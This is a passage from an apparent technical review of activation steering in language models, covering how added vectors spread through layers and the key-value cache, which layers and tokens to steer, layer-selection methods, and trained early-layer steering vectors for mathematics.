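The change also spreads from one token to later ones through attention. In every layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's stream. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the content it passes on to them. During generation, the model stores both in its key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess earlier tokens for each new one.

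A vector added before layer 6 of a 48-layer model changes the residual stream from which layers 6 to 47 compute their keys and values, so it alters the cached entries of 42 layers at each steered token. A vector added before layer 40 alters the entries of only 8 layers. If a user steers all 120 tokens of a prompt and its answer, the earlier vector alters 5,040 entries and the later one alters 960, counting each key-value pair as one entry. Many of those 5,040 changes may be tiny, though, if later layers damp the shift.

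A new token is affected by the change even if it isn't steered directly. At layer 6, it attends to the altered keys and values of the steered tokens, which changes its own residual stream. At layer 7, it attends to altered keys and values again, this time with an altered query. By the last layer, it has attended to altered keys and values 42 times, and its own altered keys and values are in the cache, where the next token will attend to them.

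The method of Turner and colleagues depends on this relay because they add the vector to the first few tokens of the prompt and evaluate predictions only at positions they did not change directly. This may also help explain why their wedding vector became less effective after layer 6. A later injection leaves fewer layers in which attention can carry the topic to the rest of the text, and an injection at the input of the last layer leaves only one. Panickssery and colleagues steered the generated tokens directly, so their method did not depend on the relay, and their best layers were later. However, their behaviours were also broader than a topic, so the choice of tokens may not be why their best layers were later.

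If a user stops adding the vector halfway through an answer, the cached keys and values of the earlier tokens remain altered until the model recomputes them from the text.

When a user steers every generated token, errors can build up in both the cache and the text. An odd word becomes part of the context for the next word and may help make that word odd too. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors. Long answers could deteriorate faster than this if one error makes another more likely.

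No study seems to have measured how quickly errors build up under steering, or whether they do so faster at early layers. Eshraghi and colleagues found that perplexity rose with the share of steered tokens in Gemma 2 2B. This could be because errors build up gradually, or because each steered token does separate harm.

### Which tokens to steer

Multiplying out the factors (I + J) in the formula gives a sum that includes αv itself, the part of the shift that no layer has changed. This term goes directly into the prediction of the next word only when the shift is applied at the last token. If the shift is applied at an earlier token, the term stays in that token's own stream, and the shift can change the prediction only when later tokens attend to that token.

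This direct route may be why Turner and colleagues reliably broke the syntax when they changed the very last position. But the damage can't be inevitable, because steering every generated token also changes the last position at every step, and the output is often readable. The size of the vector may explain the difference. In GPT-2 small, the last token tolerated a 40-degree turn of the residual stream, while Turner and colleagues' anger vector turned the stream by about 84 degrees. This explanation is a guess, because they don't give the layer or strength at which the syntax broke.

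The following comparison is based mostly on how attention works, since there seems to be no experiment that tries all of these options with the same vector:

| Tokens steered | How the vector reaches the next word | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| First few words of the prompt | Only through attention | The effect may be weak or fade in a long answer |
| Last token of the prompt | Directly for the first new word, then through attention | Broken syntax at the start of the answer |
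| Every token of the prompt | The same, with many more altered cache entries | The model may misread the request |
| Every generated token | Directly for almost every word, and through attention | Errors build up |
| Every token, including the first | Both ways throughout | All of the above, plus a disturbed attention sink |
| Every token but the first | Both ways throughout | As above, but with the attention sink intact |

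If detokenization is as fragile as the previous section suggests, steering every prompt token should be especially risky at early layers, since it could change how the model processes each word of the request. Steering only generated tokens leaves the prompt's keys and values unchanged, so the model can still process the request correctly, but the generated tokens still pass through the steered early layers.

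### Models that recover in mid-answer

Errors do not always build up. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off an off-topic answer, outputs a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and starts again, even though the steering continues. They gave five models 38 "explain how" prompts while adding an unrelated sparse autoencoder direction at every generated token. They set each direction's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model identified explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

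In one example, a model was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75, despite a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. The effect didn't depend on autoencoder directions, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%. Restarts were most common just below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering led to repetition that the model recovered from less often.

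The sparse autoencoder for the 70B model came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33. They say this gave better results and more interpretable recovery, and suggest that an earlier injection leaves the model more computation to process and perhaps correct the change. They also tested layers 22 and 34 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B, and kept layer 22 because recovery was more common there.

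The injection layers also complicate the comparison between models:

| Model | Injection layer | Layers left | Answers that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 24 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 16 | Below 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 13 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 10 | Below 1% |

The model that recovered most was also steered earliest relative to its depth, with about twice as many layers remaining as any other model. Even so, layer 33 is 41% of the way through the model, which isn't early. McKenzie and colleagues write that they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. The number of remaining layers is another possible cause. They also acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results can introduce bias.

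A further experiment suggests that much of the recovery happens between tokens rather than between layers. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to prompt a restart, even with no vector to detect inside the model's layers. Because the unsteered model computed a fresh cache from the text, the experiment doesn't show whether the continuing steering or the altered cache made the steered model's restarts rarer and less successful.

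Once the model had corrected itself, however, it resisted the vector more than could be explained by on-topic context alone. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared three steered continuations on a separate relevance scale. The continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after a passage of unsteered, on-topic text. The model's own text after the correction scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the particular words of the correction or from some process inside the model.

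Setting 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing comparable random features did not reduce it. But about half of the 26 features were more active in on-topic text, so as a group they don't simply detect steering.

### More layers to repair the change, or more to spread it

This kind of recovery restores the topic but not the grammar. It was useful in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments because they steered the model towards subjects that nobody had asked for. If a user wants the steered behaviour, however, recovery undoes the change they were trying to make.

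Some single-token evidence also suggests that having more layers after a change helps protect the output. Plateaus are flatter after an early change, so a small vector is more likely to have no effect. But the same experiments found a sharper jump, so a vector that gets past the plateau may do more harm early than it would later. The cache adds to this risk because an early change affects more of the states that later tokens read. The protection also depends on the direction of the change, since Fahradyan and colleagues changed most of Pythia 160M's predictions with tiny, carefully chosen changes to its input.

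Later layers can both repair and spread the damage from an early change, and these effects may partly cancel. In Liu's experiments, the relative vector size at which the text collapsed depended only weakly on depth. Early layers should have tolerated much larger vectors if the layers after them mainly repaired damage, and much smaller ones if those layers mainly spread it. However, this evidence is weakest for the first layers.

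Most plausibly, additional layers help with small vectors and hurt with large ones. If so, a user steering early would need to choose the strength more carefully than at a later layer, increasing it in small steps and reading the text each time. A sweep of only two or three strengths could easily jump from no effect to gibberish and miss the useful range.

### Steering several layers at once

When a user adds vectors at several layers, each resulting shift passes through the layers after it. In the small-change approximation, the final shift is the sum of these propagated shifts. With mean-difference vectors from neighbouring layers, this sum is larger than users may expect. The layer 7 vector already includes the layer 6 vector as transformed by layer 6, so adding both at full strength applies the same difference twice. Adding vectors at twelve consecutive layers produces a final shift roughly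 twelve times as large as adding one at a single layer.

The exact total depends on how well the vectors line up. Suppose that each addition has a relative size of 0.2, that the layers leave earlier additions unchanged, and that the stream grows by 4.5% per layer. At the last steered layer, the stream has turned by:

| Layers steered | Vectors point the same way | Vectors at right angles |
|---|---|---|
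| One | 11° | 11° |
| Five, each six layers apart | 32° | 17° |
| Twelve in a row | 62° | 29° |

A turn of 62 degrees corresponds to a relative size of 1.9, which is above the 1.4 to 1.7 at which Liu's vectors broke the text of Qwen and Llama models. Each of the twelve additions would be harmless on its own. Repeated steering may also prevent the repairs discussed above. Later layers have a chance to damp the shift from a single injection, but with twelve in a row, the next injection arrives only one layer later.

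This may explain much of what Ramp Labs saw in Gemma 3 27B, where steering larger groups of layers often broke the text and steering five spread-out layers did not. But the strengths at the twelve later layers add up to only 6.6, compared with 9 for the twelve in the middle. The later block still broke far more texts, so the position of the layers or the direction of the vectors must matter too.

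The obvious precaution is to divide the steering strength by the number of steered layers. Another is to add at each layer only the part of its vector that the earlier additions have not already produced.

Comparisons that hold the total dose constant are hard to find. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) between anger and joy at three layers at once. They trained a classifier on each layer to tell the two emotions apart and picked the three layers where its accuracy rose most from one layer to the next. They chose these layers to avoid steering where the model still mostly encodes spelling and syntax. They used three layers instead of one because a single jump in accuracy might be due to chance.

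For each emotion, the researchers compared steering directly towards it with first moving the residual stream towards neutral, because a straight line between anger and joy might pass through activations that the model rarely produces. Three people rated the emotional tone and coherence of 80 generated sentences. This design can show whether the route affects coherence, but not whether steering a single layer would have produced better text, because every condition steered three layers. To test that at early layers, researchers could add a vector at layer 4 and compare the resulting text with text generated by adding it at a third of the strength at each of layers 3, 4 and 5.

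## Why behaviours are hard to target from early layers

A vector added at an early layer can also leave the text fluent but the behaviour unchanged. Lowering the steering strength cannot help in that case, and raising it may only damage the text. The problem is more likely to be what the vector contains. In the first few layers, the model has computed little beyond the input words themselves, so a mean-difference vector for honesty recorded there mostly captures how honest and dishonest answers differ in wording.

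### What an early mean-difference vector contains

The multiple-choice format that Panickssery and colleagues used shows this most clearly, because the two texts in a pair differ only in the final answer letter. Before the first layer runs, the residual stream at that letter holds only the letter's stored vector, e(A) or e(B). If "A" is the target answer in a share p of the pairs, the mean-difference vector at this point is

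v = p · [e(A) − e(B)] + (1 − p) · [e(B) − e(A)] = (2p − 1) · [e(A) − e(B)]

With p = 0.6, the vector is a fifth of the difference between the two letters and pushes the model towards answering "A" regardless of the question. With p = 0.5, the vector is exactly zero. It can't contain anything about honesty or flattery until attention has carried information from the question to the letter.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, describe the same split at any layer, for datasets with the answers "Yes" and "No". The difference for pair i is

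δᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

where t comes from the two answer words and bᵢ from the behaviour. If "Yes" and "No" are the target equally often, t cancels in the average and only the behaviour part remains. At the input of the first layer, bᵢ is zero for every pair. It can grow only as the layers run, so the earliest vectors from balanced data are probably very short, and adding them at strength 1 would do very little.

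Vectors averaged over whole responses don't start at zero, but early on they mostly record which words the two sets of responses use. If flattering answers contain "wonderful" more often, the early vector points towards the stored vector for "wonderful". Word use can be quite informative. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, averaged the layer 0 activations of each film review over all its tokens and trained a classifier on the result. Even with half the tokens masked, the classifier identified the sentiment of 81 to 89% of reviews across four models.

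Word-level information may be enough to steer a model toward a topic, since text that contains the word "wedding" is likely to be at least partly about weddings. This would be consistent with Turner and colleagues' wedding vector being most effective at an early layer. Honesty, however, depends on how an answer relates to what the model has learned, so no list of words identifies it.

Early steering of behaviours might still work, because the layers after the injection could in principle turn the word-level difference into something more useful, as they do when the word is in the prompt. But these layers receive part of the word's vector mixed into another token's stream, rather than the word in its usual place, and they may not process that mixture as they would process the word.

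### Vectors recorded at one layer and added at another

Turner and colleagues added an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. The vector had almost no effect when taken from the stored word vectors, some effect when taken from just before layer 2, and the strongest effect when taken from layer 20 itself. Layers 2 to 19 therefore also seem to add something useful, unless the effects differ only because the vectors have different lengths. The evidence is informal, since Turner and colleagues judged sample completions and did not count angry ones.

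These experiments vary only the layer where the vector is recorded, so they don't show that layer 2 is a bad place to add one. An ordinary layer sweep changes the recording and injection layers together, so it can't separate their effects either. To separate them, a researcher could try the reverse transplant, recording the vector before layer 20, scaling it to suit the smaller norm of the early residual stream, and adding it before layer 2. If the text became angry, the problem would be early recording rather than early injection. If it didn't, the cause might be that layers 2 to 19 need input in a different form. Trained steering vectors avoid the problem of choosing a recording layer because they aren't made from recorded activations.

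In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues compared steering with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted existing sentences, as a ratio to the perplexity of the unmodified model, using a wedding vector from layer 16:

| Sentences | Wedding vector | The word "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

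Inserting an extra word and adding a vector from layer 16 made wedding sentences easier to predict by a similar amount. The extra word also made unrelated sentences about 13% harder to predict, while the vector left them almost unchanged, so adding the vector is not equivalent to inserting a word. Turner and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a vector from the first few layers, where the two methods should be most alike.

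### Features that describe the input and features that drive the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish between input features in sparse autoencoders, which respond to patterns in the model's input text, and output features, which have a recognizable effect on the text it generates. A feature that is active whenever a prompt mentions France is an input feature. If amplifying it doesn't make the model generate text about France, it is not an output feature, and steering with it will work poorly.

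One would expect early layers to hold mainly input features, because the model has read the words there but has not yet worked out what to write. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers some support for this, although the paper measures whole activations and not autoencoder features. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix W to the stream of an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The main score for layer k is

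A(k) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring token of W · LN(hₖ) is the correct answer

A second score is computed by passing the stream through a small trained network before applying the same output step. If only the second score is high, the stream contains the information, but not yet in a form that the output step alone can turn into the right token. Billa calls the two scores and a measure of how easily random changes disturb the output the Linear Accessibility Profile.

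The test prompts have one-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In Gemma 2 2B (26 layers), the direct score was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five types of prompt. It then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The trained network often found the answer much earlier:

| Prompts | Trained network exceeds 50% from | Direct reading exceeds 10% from |
|---|---|---|
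| Sequences | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word changes, such as opposites | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

At layer 1, the trained network may itself be computing that Thursday follows Wednesday, so the second column does not necessarily show the point at which the model has computed the answer.

Billa then steered at every layer. For each type of prompt, the steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer, such as "Spanish", and all the others. Billa added it to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. At early layers the probability did not rise, yet a simple classifier could tell the two groups of prompts apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including layer 0. The classifier may have relied on wording. Prompts with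 the answer "Spanish" tend to end in "people speak", whereas many other geography prompts end in "the capital of". A mean-difference vector built from these prompts at layer 0 would contain the same difference in wording.

Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the direct score correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the type of prompt. This is partly because both rise with depth. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant. Billa also steered prompts about London towards Paris. At layer 22, Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same method had no effect at layer 13. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but failed at layer 8.

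### Why the logit lens is a poor guide for behaviours

Billa explains the correlation with an approximation. If C stands for the final normalization and output matrix, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so a steering vector d works if C(d) favours the target token. This treats the vector as if it reached the output unchanged. For an injection at layer 24 of 26 that is reasonable. An injection at layer 3 still has more than twenty layers ahead of it, and they can turn d into something quite different. A zero score at an early layer therefore rules out only the direct route to the output.

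Broader behaviours don't follow the rule. Billa found a direct score of zero through the first 70 to 80% of the layers in all four transformer models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). Yet persona vectors steer that model best at layer 16, and the best layers for flattery and honesty in other models are often even earlier. Billa also steered refusal successfully at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and cites the refusal direction's separability score of 0.988, not the logit lens, to explain the result. A refusal can begin with many different words, so its vector doesn't have to point at any one of them.

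The single-token tests also don't show how steering failed. If the probability of "Spanish" didn't change, the model could have carried on as before, or it could have shifted probability to some irrelevant token. Billa's third measure makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. It divides the change in the output scores by the length of a small random push, and it tended to be higher at the layers where steering worked less well (a pooled correlation of −0.71). A vector of a given length therefore changed the output more at these layers, but not towards the target. This may be partly because the residual stream has a smaller norm there.

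The profile seems most useful for its intended purpose, predicting whether a fact or a single word can be steered at all. Across 24 simple two-way contrasts, the highest direct score in any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of that correlation comes from contrasts that score near zero and can hardly be steered. When Billa left them out, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above in three others.

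### Scoring layers by separability, consistency and spread

Other methods choose a layer from the same contrasting examples that produce the steering vector, without generating any text. LayerNavigator, published in 2025, adds two scores. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it,

S = D + C

D = B / (B + W)

C = average cosine similarity between v and the individual differences δᵢ

Here B is the variance between the two groups of examples along the steering vector and W is the variance within them. D is high if the groups are easy to tell apart, and C is high if most pairs differ in the same direction. LayerNavigator searches for layers where both D and C are high.

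When the answers are balanced, C should be low at the start of the model, because the difference for each pair is almost entirely +t or −t there, and these point in opposite directions. D is harder to predict because the behaviour part and the variation between questions could both be small.

TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, scores how widely the differences are spread. It rescales every coordinate, treats each δᵢ as a point and finds the shortest set of lines that connects all the points, called a minimum spanning tree. The layer with the longest tree gets the highest score:

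score = Σ lengths of the lines in the minimum spanning tree of {δ₁, …, δₙ}

Apart from an indirect effect of the rescaling, TopoSteer's score does not depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector. In one dimension, for example, differences of 1, 2 and 4 give a tree of length 3, and so do differences of 101, 102 and 104, although their average is far larger. At the input of the first layer, all points lie at +t or −t and the tree is a single line between them, so very early layers should get a low score from TopoSteer too.

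LayerNavigator and TopoSteer can rank layers in opposite orders. If the pairs at a layer vary more around the same average, W rises and D falls, but the tree gets longer. Nguyen and colleagues prove this, but the proof doesn't show which score finds better layers. It is also unclear why a wide spread should help, since a single vector then represents the individual pairs less well.

They compared the methods on six personality traits and attitudes, with about 700 pairs for each vector and 100 held-out examples for the test. The measure was the probability of the answer that matches the trait. Averaged over five Llama and Qwen models, steering one layer at strength 1 gave these results:

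| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the matching answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, with all differences scaled to length one | 79.2% |

The differences are small, and nearly all of TopoSteer's lead over LayerNavigator comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons that steered one, two or three layers at once, but this counts whichever version of TopoSteer did better each time. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

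The paper also reports the results of steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) towards conscientiousness at each layer. Steering at early layers left the result near the unsteered baseline, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers made it worse. This is some of the clearest evidence that early steering can fail without breaking the model, because a badly disrupted model would probably give different answers. However, the researchers fixed the strength at 1 and added the mean-difference vectors at their original length, so the early vectors may have been too short to have much effect.

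Testing layers directly still works better than predicting which ones to steer. W2S-Multi, which learns from test runs at candidate layers, averaged 81.3% in the same models when steering one to three layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. Its perplexity was slightly higher, at 14.5 compared with 13.8. The tests took about 16 minutes for all six tasks, roughly twice as long as TopoSteer, but this is a small delay for most users.

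### A different layer for each prompt

All of these methods except W2S-Multi choose one layer, or one set of layers, for every prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) argues that the best layer depends on the prompt. For example, a positive film review might praise the acting, while a positive restaurant review might praise the flavour of the food, and the model may represent acting and flavour at different layers.

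They measured steering with a score called steerability. For each prompt, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and calculated

m(α) = log p(target answer) − log p(opposite answer)

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these values. If m rises evenly from −3 to 3 over the range of strengths, the slope is 2. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect on the choice between the answers, and a negative slope means it shifts the choice away from the intended answer.

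Gadgil and colleagues tested every layer for each prompt in 13 multiple-choice datasets, and compared the prompt's best layer with the single layer that worked best on average:

| Model | Layers | Average gain in steerability | Average distance from the fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 55% | 3.8 layers |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 40 | 86% | 6.5 layers |

The best layer was early for some prompts and middle or late for others. Since an early mean-difference vector was sometimes the most effective available, such vectors must sometimes contain information about the behaviour. The prompts best steered from early layers are probably a minority, at least in the Llama model. If its fixed layer was close to layer 13, where Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effect, an average distance of 3.8 layers from that layer would put most of the best layers outside the first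 quarter.

The gains are also an upper limit. A prompt's best layer can't do worse than the fixed layer, because the fixed layer is one of the candidates. In normal use, nobody knows the best layer in advance, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the prompt. They report that this method, also called Where to Steer, consistently outperformed a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in the training data.

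The network can choose only layers that were best for at least one training prompt. A layer that came second for every prompt would be excluded even if steering there worked well, so the excluded layers are not necessarily places where steering has no measurable effect, as Gadgil and colleagues describe them. The method therefore can't be used to identify which early layers are useless. Steerability also doesn't measure whether generated text would be fluent, because it depends only on two answer probabilities.

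### Reading a behaviour and steering it

LayerNavigator's separability score, like many informal choices of layer, is based on the assumption that a layer where a behaviour is easy to read is also a good layer to steer. This assumption failed in Billa's early layers, where a classifier could read the target but steering did nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested the assumption in diffusion language models, which start with most or all tokens masked and fill them in over many steps. The other models discussed here generate text from left to right.

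Two of their models, MDLM and SEDD, make an unusually clean comparison. Both have 124 million parameters, 12 layers and the same training text, and differ only in the objective used for training. In MDLM, a classifier read sentiment best at layer 8. Zhou and colleagues then steered three neighbouring layers at a time with features from sparse autoencoders, and measured how far the share of positive texts moved between strengths of −3 and 3:

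| Layers of MDLM steered | Best reading accuracy among them | Change in share of positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 84.0% | 74.2 points | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 84.7% | 70.3 points | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 84.7% | 62.1 points | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 84.4% | 59.8 points | 40–43 |

Steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, before the layer where sentiment was easiest to read. Steering those layers also produced the highest perplexity, so the stronger effect may have come at the expense of output quality. In SEDD, by contrast, steering worked better closer to the layer where sentiment was easiest to read. Reading accuracy peaked at layer 11, and steering layers 8 to 10 moved the share of positive texts by 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7.

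Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which is plausible, but they didn't train more pairs of models to check. For MDLM, they suggest that an earlier change passes through more layers, which amplify it. SEDD has just as many layers, so the same should happen there, and depth alone can't explain the result. The mismatch in MDLM is also less dramatic than it sounds, because reading accuracy varied by only two percentage points from layer 5 to layer 11 and could hardly have predicted a large difference in steering.

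In a third model, LLaDA (32 layers), the autoencoder features that best separated the two groups of texts were at layer 14, but steering had by far the largest effect at layer 26. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a mild version of the pattern in MDLM, although in LLaDA the best layer for steering came after the layer with the clearest features rather than before it.

None of this evidence tests early layers directly; the lowest layer in the MDLM comparison is layer 5 of 12, at a relative depth of 42%. But it does show that reading accuracy can't establish whether an early layer will steer well. High accuracy at an early layer may come from the words alone, and a layer with slightly lower accuracy than another may steer better.

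Zhou and colleagues' practical advice is also nearly the opposite of Billa's. They found that output tokens in the larger diffusion models become fixed abruptly at a late layer, and they recommend steering general attributes before that layer, because a change there is less likely to interfere with individual words. Billa recommends waiting until the logit lens shows the answer. For a single fact, such as the city Big Ben is in, more evidence supports Billa's advice. For a behaviour that many different sentences can express, steering in most chat models succeeds at layers between these two extremes, after the model has computed the behaviour and before the words are fixed.

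## Interventions at early layers that work

Mean-difference vectors are often weak in the first layers because they mostly reflect differences in wording there. Researchers have obtained vectors in other ways: they have trained them at layer 0, placed trained vectors in front of the prompt, and assembled vectors from attention outputs elsewhere in the model. Some of these interventions work in the first quarter of a model, and on tasks much broader than steering text toward weddings, which Turner and colleagues did most effectively at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL.

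### One trained vector at each layer

The most detailed results come from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They trained steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers). Each training run added one vector to the output of one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. The vector started at zero, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it in repeated steps:

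1. The model, with the current vector added, writes 16 answers to each of 128 problems.
2. A program checks the final results and gives each answer a reward r.
3. The average reward for the same problem, r̄, serves as the baseline.
4. The vector changes so that answers with an above-average reward become more probable:

change in v ∝ average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log P(answer | problem, v)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to v. Training sets both the direction and the length of the vector, so nobody had to choose a steering strength.

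Sinii and colleagues tested every layer on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy when the model samples each token according to its probability:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector at layer 0 | 35.1% | 21.0% |
| One vector, all layers in the first quarter | 35.1–36.9% | 21.0–22.6% |
| One vector at the best layer | 40.1% (layer 16) | 24.7% (layer 9) |
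| One vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

In the Qwen model, a single vector at layer 0 achieved about 70% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, compared with about 87% at the best layer. Late layers did worst. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 achieved only about 21%, apparently because the normalization at the input of layer 25 limits their effect. Most of this shortfall disappeared when Sinii and colleagues placed the vector just after that normalization.

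Part of the improvement comes from making the model's choices less random. The unsteered models already reached 24.8% (Qwen) and 21.5% (Llama) when they always picked the most probable token. The Llama vector at layer 0 therefore improved sampled answers no more than switching off sampling would have. With sampling also off for the steered models, vectors in the first quarter of layers reached 37.4 to 41.7% in Qwen but only 22.4 to 25.9% in Llama. Early steering clearly worked in Qwen, but its benefit in Llama was modest and varied by layer.

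Sinii and colleagues measured accuracy but not fluency. With the vector at layer 0, Qwen solved 69.5% of the problems in MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, compared with 37.7% without steering, so at least two thirds of its answers must have been coherent enough to reach the right result. The remaining answers could have been incoherent, and the reward doesn't penalize clumsy sentences as long as the result is correct.

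This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that early steering breaks grammar. Ramp Labs saw such damage in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is closely related to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and has the same number of layers. The two experiments differ in the target, the vector's direction and probably its length. In Sinii and colleagues' experiment, a vector that ruined the text would also have reduced the reward during training.

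The trained vectors also acted on every token. If that includes the first token, the vectors at layers 0 to 2 of the Qwen model altered it before the massive activations form. In that case, steering the first token this early is evidently not always harmful, although training may have found directions that do not affect the massive activations.

### Why an early vector can differ from the later direction

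One might expect the layer 0 vector to turn into the layer 14 vector on its way through the model. Sinii and colleagues tested this by measuring how much steering at one layer shifts the residual stream at each later layer. They then calculated two cosine similarities for the shift at each token, one with the average shift over all tokens and one with the vector they had trained at that later layer. For steering at layer 0 of the Qwen model, the results were:

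| Later layer | Similarity to the average shift | Similarity to the vector trained there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

By the middle of the model, the shift was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there. For comparison, two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. In Llama, the cosine similarity had already fallen to 0.05 by layer 4.

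One reason an early vector can still work is that later layers transform it. In the small-change approximation, a vector v added early arrives at a later layer as Mv, where M is the product of the (I + J) factors of the layers in between. Only Mv has to point in a useful direction. For example, if these layers rotated every shift by 90 degrees, adding (1, 0) early would have the same effect as adding (0, 1) at the later layer, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

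*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors trained to make a model perform a task without examples. Their effect passed through the model largely linearly. When a vector was injected at an early layer, the layers after it mainly rotated the vector towards directions related to the task, whereas after a late injection they mainly stretched it. The trained vectors were also more accurate than vectors extracted from activations and could be used at more layers and token positions.

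Rotation can't fully explain the mathematics vectors, because Sinii and colleagues compared the later vector with the early vector's shift after that shift had passed through the layers in between. The second reason is that different shifts at the same layer can have similar effects. If accuracy depended only on x + y, for example, the shifts (1, 0) and (0, 1) would help equally despite being orthogonal. The shift from an early vector also differs from token to token by layer 14, which a single vector added to every token there can't reproduce.

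The effects of steering at different layers become more alike near the output. Sinii and colleagues averaged the shift after the last layer for each injection layer and compared the averages. The cosine similarity was at least 0.75 for any two injection layers other than the last, but only about 0.21 between the last layer and the others. The last layer's vector mainly makes the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding this word to the end of the prompt, without steering, raised Qwen's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers must do something else as well, but Sinii and colleagues traced the mechanism only for the last two layers.

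They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. The high similarity at the output suggests that these mechanisms still lead to much the same result.

The choice of direction still matters. Sinii and colleagues trained additional vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original one and to each other, and accuracy fell with each new vector. But a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by Turner, reported more than 800 orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code, so the number of usable directions may depend on the behaviour or the model.

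### Older methods that train a change near the input

Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021, makes its change before the first layer runs. It places k trained vectors in front of the stored vectors of the user's tokens,

[p₁, …, pₖ, e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)]

and adjusts only p₁ to pₖ by gradient descent. In an 11-billion-parameter model, this came close to full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, though it did considerably worse in small models.

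Prompt tuning shows that a trained change at the very start of a model can have a strong effect, but it is less risky than adding a vector to every token because it leaves the embeddings of the user's words unchanged. If a word is split into two tokens, the first layers still receive both intact. The trained vectors influence the text only when later tokens attend to them. SuperGLUE also requires only short answers, so good scores on it don't establish that a model with a tuned prompt writes well.

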